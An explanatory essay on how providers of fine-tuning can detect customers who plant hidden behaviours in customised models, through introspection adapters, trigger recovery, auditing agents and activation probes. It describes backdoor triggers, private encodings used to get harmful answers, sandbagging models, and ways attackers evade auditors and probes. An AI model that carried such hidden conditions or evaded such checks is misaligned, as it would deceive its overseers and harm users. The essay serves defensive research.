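Thompson added two hidden rules to the compiler. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it inserted an extra password that Thompson knew. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both rules into that version. Thompson built this compiler once, then deleted the rules from its source code. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the corrupted one would still contain both rules.

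Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A provider that relies on a self-check is like a programmer who uses the corrupted compiler to build a clean one, because it asks a model that the customer has shaped whether the customer's requests are safe. Thompson's rules were exact, though, while a model learns a hidden condition from examples and may respond to it unreliably.

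Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), proposed a way to catch the attack with a second compiler. For a compiler that builds itself, it works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

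Two different compilers usually produce different machine code, so the compiler produced in the first step will not match the suspect compiler. But it should follow the same source code, so the compiler it produces in the second step should be identical to the suspect. If it is, the source code accurately describes the suspect compiler, and programmers can look for malicious rules by reading it. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's rules and its source does not, the second step's output will differ from the suspect. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including one he had deliberately corrupted.

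The second compiler can be slow, or even malicious, as long as its hidden rules do not affect this particular check. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler's answer is therefore less demanding than Thompson's, because the defender needs only an independent tool that the attacker did not prepare for, rather than one they built entirely themselves. By the same reasoning, a judge that the customer never influenced can be a valuable check on a customised model even if it makes mistakes.

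The method does not transfer to judges because it needs an exact test of equality, and two honest judges will disagree about some requests. A disagreement is therefore not proof of corruption. The second compiler must also be able to process the suspect compiler's source code, just as a second judge must be able to read the customer's messages. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, the outside judges missed more harmful requests than the self-check did on ordinary-looking encodings, although nobody had corrupted any judge's verdicts.

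The corruption is also in a different place. Thompson's attack corrupts the compiler and leaves the source code clean, whereas a hostile customer corrupts the fine-tuning data and leaves the provider's training software intact. If the provider repeated the training with different software, the new model would probably learn the same false verdicts, and comparing the two models would not expose them. Wheeler's method helps programmers because they can work out what a program will do by reading its source code, but nobody can work out every verdict a model will give by reading its training examples.

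## Asking a customised model what it has been taught

A provider can also ask a customised model what its training changed. It needs to ask only once, before release, and the question does not have to contain the hidden condition. Suppose a customer has taught the model to pass any harmful request that mentions a heron. A test set without herons would miss this, but an accurate answer from the model would reveal it.

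By default, models do not answer well when asked what they have been taught. They tend to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, and a hostile customer can train them to deny having any unusual behaviour. Researchers have therefore tried training models to give better answers, and have also tried to find out what a customised model has been taught without relying on what it says about itself.

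### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters*, published in April 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme, trains models to describe what they have learned. A provider would use the method like this:

1. Make several hundred copies of the base model and train each to have a known behaviour. One copy might downplay fire risks, while another adds mistakes only when a user asks it to correct spelling.
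2. Write general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and pair them with a description of each copy's behaviour.
3. Train one extra adapter, shared by all the copies, that makes each copy give its own description.
4. Collect reports from copies held back from step 3, score their accuracy, and train the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.
5. Attach the adapter to an unknown customised model and ask it the same questions.

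In step 3, each copy runs with its own adapter Δᵢ and the shared adapter A. Training changes only A, to reduce the average of −log p(description | question) over all the copies. The same question has a different right answer for each copy, so A cannot succeed by memorising one description and has to use whatever Δᵢ changed. A seems to need little capacity for this. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer kept 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that the information was already easy to reach.

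The researchers tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. The benchmark's creators had also trained these models to deny the behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Ten guesses is generous, and because every model had a hidden behaviour, the test could not measure how often the method would report one in a model that had none.

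The test closest to a private encoding used nine models trained to answer harmful requests only in code. Software condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses. One of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and at least one run succeeded for seven of the nine models. The adapter had seen no encoded text during its training. Its reports described the attack's effect (the model no longer refused harmful requests) but never mentioned the code. A provider would learn from them that something was wrong, but not how to read the messages.

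None of the models was a corrupted judge. The closest were two that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without that behaviour. But the details were usually wrong. The answers tended to describe passwords and subjects like those in the adapter's training examples, so a provider might waste time looking for a password that did not exist.

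A provider that suspects a particular behaviour can ask about it directly. The adapter correctly answered more than 90% of questions about whether a model had a named behaviour after the researchers added yes-or-no questions to its training. A provider could include corrupted judges among its training copies and then ask whether the model ever labels harmful requests as safe.

### Blind spots and false reports

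The adapter often reports behaviours that a model does not have. When the researchers attached it to the unmodified base model, many of its reports described behaviours from the adapter's own training examples. These false reports are a serious problem for a provider whose customers are mostly honest.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured how much the results vary. They asked each of eight customised versions of Qwen3 14B 100 general questions and collected five answers to every question. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour.

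| What the model had learned | Hit rate of the introspection adapter |
|---|---|
| Adding French phrases to replies | 1.00 |
| Formatting replies as a computer terminal session | 1.00 |
| Giving harmful advice on sea-related topics | 0.37 |
| Bringing up German nationalism | 0.33 |
| Giving false answers | 0.08 |
| Phrasing replies as requests for cooperation | Near 0 |
| Replying entirely in French after a hidden marker | 0.00 |
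| Thorough answers (control with no hidden behaviour) | 0.36 |

Even these hit rates overstate how often the adapter was right, because a question counts as a hit if any of its five answers is right. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being right, a question would still count as a hit about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The adapter also gave no sign when it failed. For the model that switched to French and the one that asked for cooperation, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour.

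The customer's training settings also made a large difference. When Kutsyk and Zieliński taught the French-phrases behaviour with a larger and more strongly weighted customer adapter, the hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. A provider could reduce this problem by building its training copies with the same range of settings it offers customers, but it would still not know in advance whether the method worked on a particular customer's model.

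The opening of a reply can also cause a false report. If it is misleading, a model with the adapter attached describes a behaviour it was never taught. Even a neutral opening can lead the base model to make a false claim, with or without the adapter. The provider controls the opening during an audit, so it can avoid misleading the model by not writing one that assumes the model was taught bad behaviour.

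Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) reports an attack that hides a malicious customisation from introspection adapters, and confirms that it works on seven of the models published with the adapter method.

### Reports tailored to one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative trains a new reporting adapter for each customised model, using that customer's data. They call it SAR. It starts by running up to 500 of the customer's prompts and an equal number of neutral prompts through the customised model. The difference between the average activations is

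v = mean(h on customer's prompts) − mean(h on neutral prompts),

where h is the list of activations just before the model starts to answer. The vector v is meant to represent what the model has learned to do with the customer's prompts.

Training then pushes the model's activations towards v while the model answers general questions about itself. At each chosen layer the penalty is max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)), where the cosine measures how closely the activation h points in the same direction as v. A cosine of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and anything above 0.2 gives none. On its own, this penalty could make the model perform the behaviour, for example by answering in French, so a second penalty keeps it describing the behaviour in ordinary English.

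SAR had an average hit rate of 0.66 on the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and its hit rate never fell below 0.10. False reports made up 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of the adapter's. An AI model scored the answers. When human raters checked a sample, the estimated reduction in false reports was between 1.3-fold and 1.7-fold instead of twofold, but every rater still found a lower rate for SAR.

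The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned rather than merely repeat its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at several points during training. When the model had barely learned to switch, SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08. Once it switched reliably, the hit rate rose above 0.50, even though the training file was the same throughout.

SAR identifies the behaviour but not the condition that triggers it, and its reports often include a made-up condition. For example, a report might be right that a model switches to French but wrong that a Spanish greeting triggers the switch. For a corrupted judge, the provider would learn that the verdicts were unreliable but not which requests to test. SAR could also work poorly if the customer's prompts are in a private encoding and the neutral ones are not, because v may then mostly represent the difference between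 encoded text and English.

### Training a model to name its hidden condition

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to recover the condition itself. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion weights to misbehave when a certain phrase appeared, then asked the models to guess the phrase. The score is the overlap between the guess and the true phrase,

overlap = words in both / words in either,

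so guessing "Scottish" when the phrase is "brutally Scottish" scores 0.5. In a first experiment with two of the models, the score was 0 even when each had 200 guesses per question. The models had learned that the phrase leads to misbehaviour, but could not work backwards from misbehaviour to the phrase. Training them on reversed examples, with the response first and the prompt second, raised the scores only to about 0.02 and 0.04.

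Shen and colleagues then rewarded the models for guesses that worked. In one case the hidden phrase made a model comply with harmful requests. The model proposed a phrase, and software added it to ten such requests and counted how many a frozen copy of the model now answered. The reward was

R = E(1 + L) / 2,

where E is the share of requests on which the phrase worked and L is a score that falls as the phrase gets longer. A five-token phrase that worked on eight of ten requests would have an L of 0.9 and a reward of 0.76. Good guesses went into a store that the training reused, because they were rare at first.

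After this training, the average overlap on five different attacks was between 0.54 and 1.00, with five guesses per question. The recovered phrases could also be used to repair the model that complied with harmful requests. It had complied 79% of the time when its phrase was present, and retraining it to refuse requests containing the recovered phrases cut this to 5%.

The provider does not have to trust the model's guesses, because it tests each one on the model's behaviour. But it must know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. In a self-check, the provider is looking for a phrase that changes the verdict on harmful requests from "unsafe" to "safe". Shen and colleagues did not test corrupted judges, but the same reward could be adapted to them.

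The method suits short phrases, but a customer could instead use a topic, a writing style or a pattern in a private encoding. A working phrase also doesn't prove that somebody planted it, because the model trained to write insecure code produced several natural phrases that had the same effect as the planted one.

### Noticing and reporting misbehaviour

A model might also report misbehaviour after it has happened. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written the start of their reply. They wrote the opening words of ten open models' replies to harmful requests, which often led the models to continue with harmful content. They then asked each model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

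Where the forced opening had changed whether a model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the replies as intended. To check that a model was not simply disowning everything, the researchers calculated

gap = share of ordinary replies claimed − share of forced replies claimed.

Qwen3 14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points, but still claimed 12.7% of the forced replies. The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, Qwen3 14B almost always said no, whether or not someone had.

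The models seem to have relied mainly on detecting that the content was harmful. When the researchers removed a refusal-related direction from the activations of six models, the gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in each. A customer who weakens a model's refusals may therefore also weaken its ability to detect that something went wrong.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained models to answer the first question better, the gap widened in all six that had at least 8 billion weights. The training did not help with the question about tampering, and it made most models more likely to comply when an attacker supplied the first words of a reply. On Gemma 3 27B, the success rate of this attack rose by as much as 28.6 percentage points. They recommend screening outputs with an independent guardrail.

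Developers can also train agents to report misbehaviour while it is happening. They take transcripts in which an agent secretly pursues a harmful side task, insert a call to a reporting tool beside each harmful step, and fine-tune the agent on the result so that it learns to send the report as part of the misbehaviour. This can catch actions that look innocent to an outside monitor, and the training carries over to some situations in which nobody told the agent to misbehave. But an attacker can suppress the reports by describing the side task as routine work. Adding an outside monitor gives better protection. A customer who fine-tunes the model after the provider has trained it could defeat this training more directly, by including examples of the same misbehaviour without a report.

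### An outside auditor

Another option is to have a separate model investigate the customised one. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that used Claude Sonnet 4, which the customer had not trained. The agent could read the customer's training data, query the base and customised models side by side, and run 330 harmful prompts. It could also adapt those prompts to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a hidden phrase or translating them into a code.

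In one audit, the agent read three training examples and worked out the private encoding. It encoded a request for bomb-making instructions and sent it to both models. The base model could not understand it, but the customised model gave a harmful answer, which the agent decoded. This is an improvement, because researchers had assumed in 2024 that such an encoding would defeat outside judges. However, the agent had more difficulty using a second code, which was hidden in poetry.

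| What the agent could do | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run the standard harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question both models and adapt the prompts | 47.7% |
| All of these, with summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Questioning the models without the training data was almost useless because the agent did not know what to ask. The data gives an auditor an advantage over someone who writes test cases blindly, because a customer who wants to teach a model a hidden condition normally has to include it in the examples. In one of the datasets, the agent identified a phrase that set such a condition.

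False alarms are the main obstacle to using the agent. If 100 of every 100,000 customisations were hostile, an agent with the best rates above would catch 56 of them and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right. The provider would have to investigate further before rejecting anyone. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from repeated audits of only five harmless models. Some of the false alarms in those audits were partly justified, since harmless training had weakened the models' safeguards.

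Repeating the audit improves detection. Egler and colleagues had a lead agent review ten separate audits before giving its own score. When the agents could only read the training data and question the models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

Later methods compare the two models more systematically. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) measures how their responses differ on a list of candidate tasks. It missed most poisoned models when the list left out the task the attacker had targeted, and it could not easily distinguish harmless changes from poisoning. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses the changes training made to the weights to separate harmful customisations from harmless ones, with an average AUROC of 0.995 when 5% of the training was harmful. This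 score is much better than the auditing agent's, but the task was narrower, and one of the attacks that Egler and colleagues collected needed only 1% of the training to be harmful.

### Recovering a dataset's lesson in words

An auditor that reads the training data can miss a trait that no single example shows. In subliminal learning, a model told to love cats writes thousands of number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to prefer cats too. Of the eight attacks in Egler and colleagues' collection, the auditing agent had the most trouble with one that used numbers written by a misaligned model.

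Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recover such lessons with a method called SALVE. Instead of changing the base model's weights to fit a dataset, SALVE looks for an instruction s that makes the dataset's outputs more probable, by minimising

loss(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

over the dataset's inputs x and outputs y. If a model wrote the outputs while following some instruction s*, the expected loss equals a constant plus a measure of how much the model's outputs under s differ from those under s*. That difference is zero when s is s*, so no other instruction can fit better.

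Searching through every possible instruction is impossible, so SALVE approximates the answer:

1. It adjusts a list of 128 vectors, which take the place of a written instruction, until the base model predicts the data well.
2. It asks the base model to repeat its instructions, which turns the vectors into sentences.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it tries 64 continuations and keeps the four under which the model best predicts a sample of the data.

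SALVE produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also turned vectors into text succeeded in 7 of 20, and seven other search methods never succeeded. SALVE also worked on some datasets that did not change the second model's preference, so it can detect a preference in the data before any training.

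SALVE was less reliable when the researchers instilled the preference by altering the first model's activations instead of giving it an instruction. In about a third of those runs, SALVE evaluated a text that named the animal but discarded it, usually for a more generic one that fitted the data better. The same could happen with a customer's file. If 99% of the examples are support tickets and 1% teach false verdicts, the best short description may be "You answer support tickets politely." A private encoding may also be too complicated to describe in a few sentences.

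SALVE and the auditing agent therefore suit different attacks. SALVE can find a lesson spread thinly over the whole dataset, while an agent that summarises every part of the data is more likely to notice a few unusual examples.

### What the customer can still influence

The customer's training affects some of these methods directly. Others depend only on the data the customer supplies.

| Method | What produces the answer | What the customer can influence |
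|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | The customised model with the provider's adapter | The model that answers |
| SAR | The customised model with an adapter made for it | The model that answers and the data used to make the adapter |
| Training to name a hidden condition | Guesses from the customised model, tested on its behaviour | The guesses and the behaviour |
| Reports of its own misbehaviour | The customised model | The reports |
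| Auditing agent | A separate model | The data it reads and the replies it receives |
| SALVE | The base model | The data |

An introspection adapter gives the provider some advantage because the provider trains last. The adapter overcame the training in denial that AuditBench's models had received, but that training was not designed to defeat it. Merrill and Medley designed their attack to defeat the adapter, and the attack worked.

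A customer cannot train the auditing agent or the base model to lie, but can write data that misleads them. Egler and colleagues suggest that an attacker might add examples stating that the dataset is harmless and that the auditor should ignore any sign to the contrary. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, though a more skilled attacker might succeed.

A provider can use a report from the customised model as a lead without believing it. If the model reports that it approves harmful requests mentioning herons, the auditor can take 100 harmful requests, add a heron to each, and compare the verdicts with those on the originals. This test takes 200 queries, which is all the provider loses if the report is false. A true report would identify the hidden condition that ordinary test cases had missed.

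## Reading the model's internal activity instead of its verdict

A customer's training examples specify what the customised model should write, which can include a false verdict, but they do not directly specify its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The provider runs the model, so it can record the activations for every request.

To answer an encoded question about making poison, the model has to work out what the question is about, and this should leave a trace in its activations. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, might find that trace without asking the model for a verdict. However, a model could understand a request without registering that it is harmful. Orgad and colleagues found that models use largely separate weights to write harmful answers and to detect harm, so only experiments can show whether a probe for harm works on a customised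 model.

### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, h, for every token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and an offset b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The provider finds w and b by training on prompts that it has labelled harmful or harmless. The model itself does not change.

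Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5. A request for poison produces the activations (2, 1). The total is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. A request for a cake recipe produces (0, 1), a total of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.7, the provider blocks the first request and allows the second.

Customisation changes the activations, but only some changes affect the score. Adding (2, 3) to every prompt's activations would leave the total unchanged, because 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 0. A real list has thousands of numbers, so activations can move in many directions without affecting the probe. Subtracting 1 from the first number would instead lower both totals by 1.5, so the poison request would score 0.50 and the cake recipe 0.05. The probe would still rank them correctly, so its AUROC would not change, but the poison request would now pass.

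Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* has about 262,000 weights, while a comparable classifier built by adding an adapter to the same model has about 90 million.

### One probe for many customised models

The probe in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* did better than the self-check on both ordinary-looking encodings in the CIFR benchmark. It read the activations at layer 32 of Llama 3.1 70B at the last token of the input, by which point the model had processed the whole request. The researchers trained the probe on activations from models customised on eight datasets, four harmless and four that each taught a private encoding. Training on several models makes the probe less likely to rely on a quirk of one model and more likely to work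 on a new one.

They then tested the probe on three encodings absent from its training data. It caught 96.8% of harmful requests in an encoding of the same type as two from its training, 99.3% in the second ordinary-looking encoding, and 99.5% in an encoding of an entirely new type. The lowest score came from an encoding that closely resembled the training ones, so unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the misses.

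A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unseen encodings. Adding one family of encodings to the training data greatly improved detection of the others, and each further family helped a little more. On plain text, a probe can do well by picking up traces of particular words and phrases. Many of those clues don't work on encoded examples, so training on both makes the probe rely more on whatever the plain and encoded requests have in common, which may be their meaning.

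The probe may also have learned in training to treat any encoded text as harmful. CIFR contains no harmless requests in these encodings, so it cannot rule this out for the probe or the self-check.

### Probes carried over from the base model

A provider would find it simpler to train one probe on the base model and attach it to every customer's model. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, published in April 2026, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers built probes for the base model, then trained adapters that taught the model five encodings that replaced or rearranged individual characters.

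Turning the adapter on raised the main probe's AUROC on encoded text from about 0.60, which is close to guessing, to as much as 0.9885. Its AUROC on plain text was 0.999. The probe was not trained on any of these customised models, so its success is better evidence than CIFR's results that probes can respond to the meaning of encoded text.

This probe used much more information than CIFR's. It combined activations from all layers into a total at every token, then averaged the totals over windows of 16 tokens. During training, the score for a whole exchange was the average of its eight highest windows. If one alarming word has a total of 8 and the 15 tokens around it have totals of −1, the window averages −0.44, so a single word is unlikely to trigger the probe.

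The two studies seem to disagree about whether training on plain text is enough, perhaps partly because of how they scored probes. CIFR counted correct decisions, which depend on a threshold, whereas AUROC does not depend on one. If learning an encoding lowered every score by a similar amount, a probe would make many wrong decisions but still have a high AUROC. One of the April study's training sets also contained attacks that disguise harmful text, which may have prepared its probes for encodings.

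The April probes score conversations as the model writes its reply, so they can use the reply as well as the request. A provider that wants to block a request before the model answers would need to measure how well the probes perform on the request alone.

### How often customisation makes a probe stale

Duan (2026) reached a more worrying result in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of change to the models. Some changes quantised the models, storing their weights at lower precision to save memory. The others added adapters trained to follow general instructions, behave safely or remove private information from text. The study covered four kinds of probe at six layers, with five versions of each, making 2,520 cases in total.

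| Change to the model | Cases | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% |
| Adapter kept separate | 720 | 43.3% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% |
| Adapter on a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% |

In about one in seven of the adapter cases, the probe's AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

Across all the changes combined, harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 in 36% of cases and privacy probes in 57%. These rates understate the risk for a provider of fine-tuning because they include quantisation, which caused only 16 such losses across all four kinds of probe. Harmfulness probes had 226 such losses, so at least 210 must have come from the 420 cases with an adapter, a rate of at least 50%. The same calculation gives at least 82% for privacy probes.

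The activations usually still contained the information, but no longer where the old probe measured it. New probes that Duan trained on a sample of the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

New probes need labelled prompts, so Duan also tried a repair that uses only unlabelled ones. The provider runs each prompt through the base model and the customised model, and records their activations as h and h′ respectively. It then fits a matrix A that makes Ah′ as close as possible to h, and gives Ah′ to the original probe. If customisation had swapped the two numbers in the earlier example, the poison request would produce (1, 2) and score only 0.27. The matrix would swap the numbers back and restore the score of 0.82.

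Duan tested the repair on 216 cases. The probe was stale in 111 of them, and the repair worked in all of those. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. But the harmfulness probes far exceeded it, returning to an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before customisation. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

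Private encodings make this repair harder. The base model cannot decode an encoded prompt, so mapping the customised model's activations onto the base model's would push them towards activations for gibberish. The provider could fit A on plain text and hope that it also works for encoded text, but Duan did not test this. The provider could also pair each encoded prompt in the customised model with a plain version in the base model, but this would require reliable translations.

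### Why the results differ

Two other studies found that probes mostly kept their AUROC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC hardly changed. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that do not affect the score. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) also found only tiny changes in AUROC across 18 main comparisons between successive public versions of models.

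| Study | Size of models | What the probe read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Segment-Level Coherence* | 8 billion weights | All layers, windows of 16 tokens | 0.999 on plain text, up to 0.9885 on learned encodings |
| Duan | 2 and 7 billion | One layer, last token; six layers tested | Loss of at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of adapter cases |
| Tsatsos | 7 to 32 billion | Best layer, average of last 8 tokens | Change of −0.011 to +0.027 |
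| Shire and Kim | About 4 to 9 billion | Best layer, average over the text | Change of at most 0.006 |

Some of the difference comes from how hard the task was to begin with. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with centres d widths apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.999, the April probe's result on plain text, corresponds to a d of about 4.4. Losing a quarter of that distance would lower the AUROC only to 0.990. Duan's harmfulness probes started at a median of 0.946, or a d of about 2.3. Losing a quarter of that would take them to 0.886, well past the 0.05 line. The same relative damage can therefore look negligible in one study and serious in another.

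Duan's four kinds of probe fit this explanation. Probes for requests a model should refuse started at 0.993 and lost at least 0.05 in 8% of cases. The corresponding figures were 0.983 and 21% for high-stakes situations, 0.946 and 36% for harmfulness, and 0.848 and 57% for privacy.

The choice of layer probably matters too. Duan counted six fixed layers equally, while Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, chose the layer where the probe worked best on the original model. Shire and Kim trained nine adapters for Mistral 7B, and none of the probes at the chosen layer became stale by Duan's criteria when results were averaged over five versions of each probe.

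Probe design may also explain why the results differ. Duan's probes read the last token, where the model prepares to answer, so training that changes the answers may disturb activity there more than in the rest of the text. CIFR's probe used the last token successfully, but it had been trained on several customised models. In the April study, probes worked better on the outputs of components within each layer than on the running total that one layer passes to the next, which Duan's probes read. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. A provider should expect a well-designed probe to still work on many customised models, but has to test it on each one.

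### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Testing a probe by AUROC alone can miss a serious failure. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1% and kept that threshold when the model changed. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Out of a million harmless requests a day, the probe would block about 151,000 instead of about 10,000. In another case the scores moved the other way, and the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

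The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the subject of the training data. After 25 steps of adapter training, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target for a model trained on everyday instructions and 21 times for one trained on a safety dataset. The software company's support tickets are closer to the everyday instructions, but a customer who trains a model to moderate comments might cause a change more like the one from the safety dataset.

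A provider can correct the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the customised model and choosing a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. In Shire and Kim's tests, this returned the rate to within 2% of its target. Realigning the activations alone is not enough. One of the two kinds of map they tried maintained AUROC, but the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

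The prompts used to reset the threshold have to be harmless. When an attacker replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts that scored highly, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests. This is a problem for private encodings, because the customer may be the only source of harmless messages in that encoding.

Changing the threshold also cannot fix a probe that responds to the wrong thing. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The software company's tickets about killing orphans could easily fall into the second group.

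### Whether a probe is a trusted judge

The customer has no influence over w and b in a probe trained only on the base model, so the probe by itself counts as a trusted judge. But its score also depends on h, which comes from a network the customer trained, so the probe is only partly trusted. With CIFR's method, a hostile customer would also gain some influence over the probe's weights if the provider included that customer's model among those used to train the probe.

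Training can teach a model to evade probes, and Shire and Kim cite work in which the model also evaded probes not used in the training. A fine-tuning customer is less able to do this than the researchers who demonstrated it, because the customer supplies only text and the training objective rewards only matching outputs. The customer also doesn't know which layer the provider reads, can't see the probe's scores, and on a closed model can't see the activations either.

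A customer may be able to get around those obstacles. If the base model is open, as it is for Microsoft's shared adapters, a customer can study the same network on their own computers and build probes that may resemble the provider's. They can also see which of their requests the provider blocks. A customer may also weaken the provider's probes without trying to, since half of Duan's harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC after adapter training that wasn't designed to fool them. A provider that never retests its probes could therefore miss harmful requests from a customer who had done nothing to evade them.

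The provider can use several probes, and can train some of them after the customer's training. CIFR found a lot of redundant information in the activations that such probes could use. It trained a probe, removed the information that probe had used from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes were almost perfect, and those up to about the 300th still did better than guessing. If a model's activations concealed harm from one probe, others might still detect it. The number of successful probes may be inflated, though, because blunt harmful requests differ from harmless ones in many ways besides being harmful.

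The provider should also compare detection rates before and after customisation for each category of harm, using labelled prompts that the customer has never seen. Shire and Kim found that this comparison exposed a targeted loss of detection that an overall AUROC check had missed. However, they designed it after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker who expected it. Like any set of planted test cases, these prompts can miss a change that appears only under a hidden condition.

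A probe still has an advantage over a self-check because the provider can run it on the request alone, without asking the model whether the request is harmful. Training the model to answer that question falsely may therefore have little effect on what the probe reads. Neither CIFR nor the April study tested this, because neither used models trained to give false verdicts.

### Whether another run or another model would do

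The customer would have less influence if the probe could read the same information from a network the customer had not trained. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Their monitors were adapters that read a whole conversation, rather than linear probes. In the main test, the monitors had to predict whether a hint from the user had changed the model's answer. Some read the activations from the original conversation. Others read those from a replay in which the researchers had paraphrased the user's text, packed the whole conversation into a single message, or added an instruction at the start.

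Monitors that read the original activations did best, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, but their lead over the best replay was at most 0.014. The lead was often larger on cases where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. A provider can therefore probably check a request in a separate run, or recheck a logged conversation later, without losing much performance. It should keep the exact text, because paraphrased replays did clearly worse and unreadable messages can't be paraphrased.

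Oldfield and colleagues used the same model for the original run and the replays, so their result does not show that the base model could replace the customised one. For private encodings it almost certainly could not, because the April probe performed close to chance with the adapter off. The probe can work without the original run, but only with a network that has learned the encoding.

### Translating activations into words

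A probe measures one property that the provider chose in advance. A tool that described activations in words might also reveal what an encoded message is about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models to do this. The first model writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

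The descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic's auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. But the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so a description could leave out the one harmful detail in a long request and still let the second model rebuild most of the activation.

Anthropic has a growing need for such tools because its newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A description of the activations may be incomplete, so a provider should treat it as a lead rather than a verdict. If it suggested that an encoded message was about poison, the provider could hold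 the message back and look for other evidence.

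## Combining trusted and untrusted judges

A self-check, a probe and an outside judge may disagree about the same request, so the provider needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. That rule determines how much damage a corrupted self-check can do.

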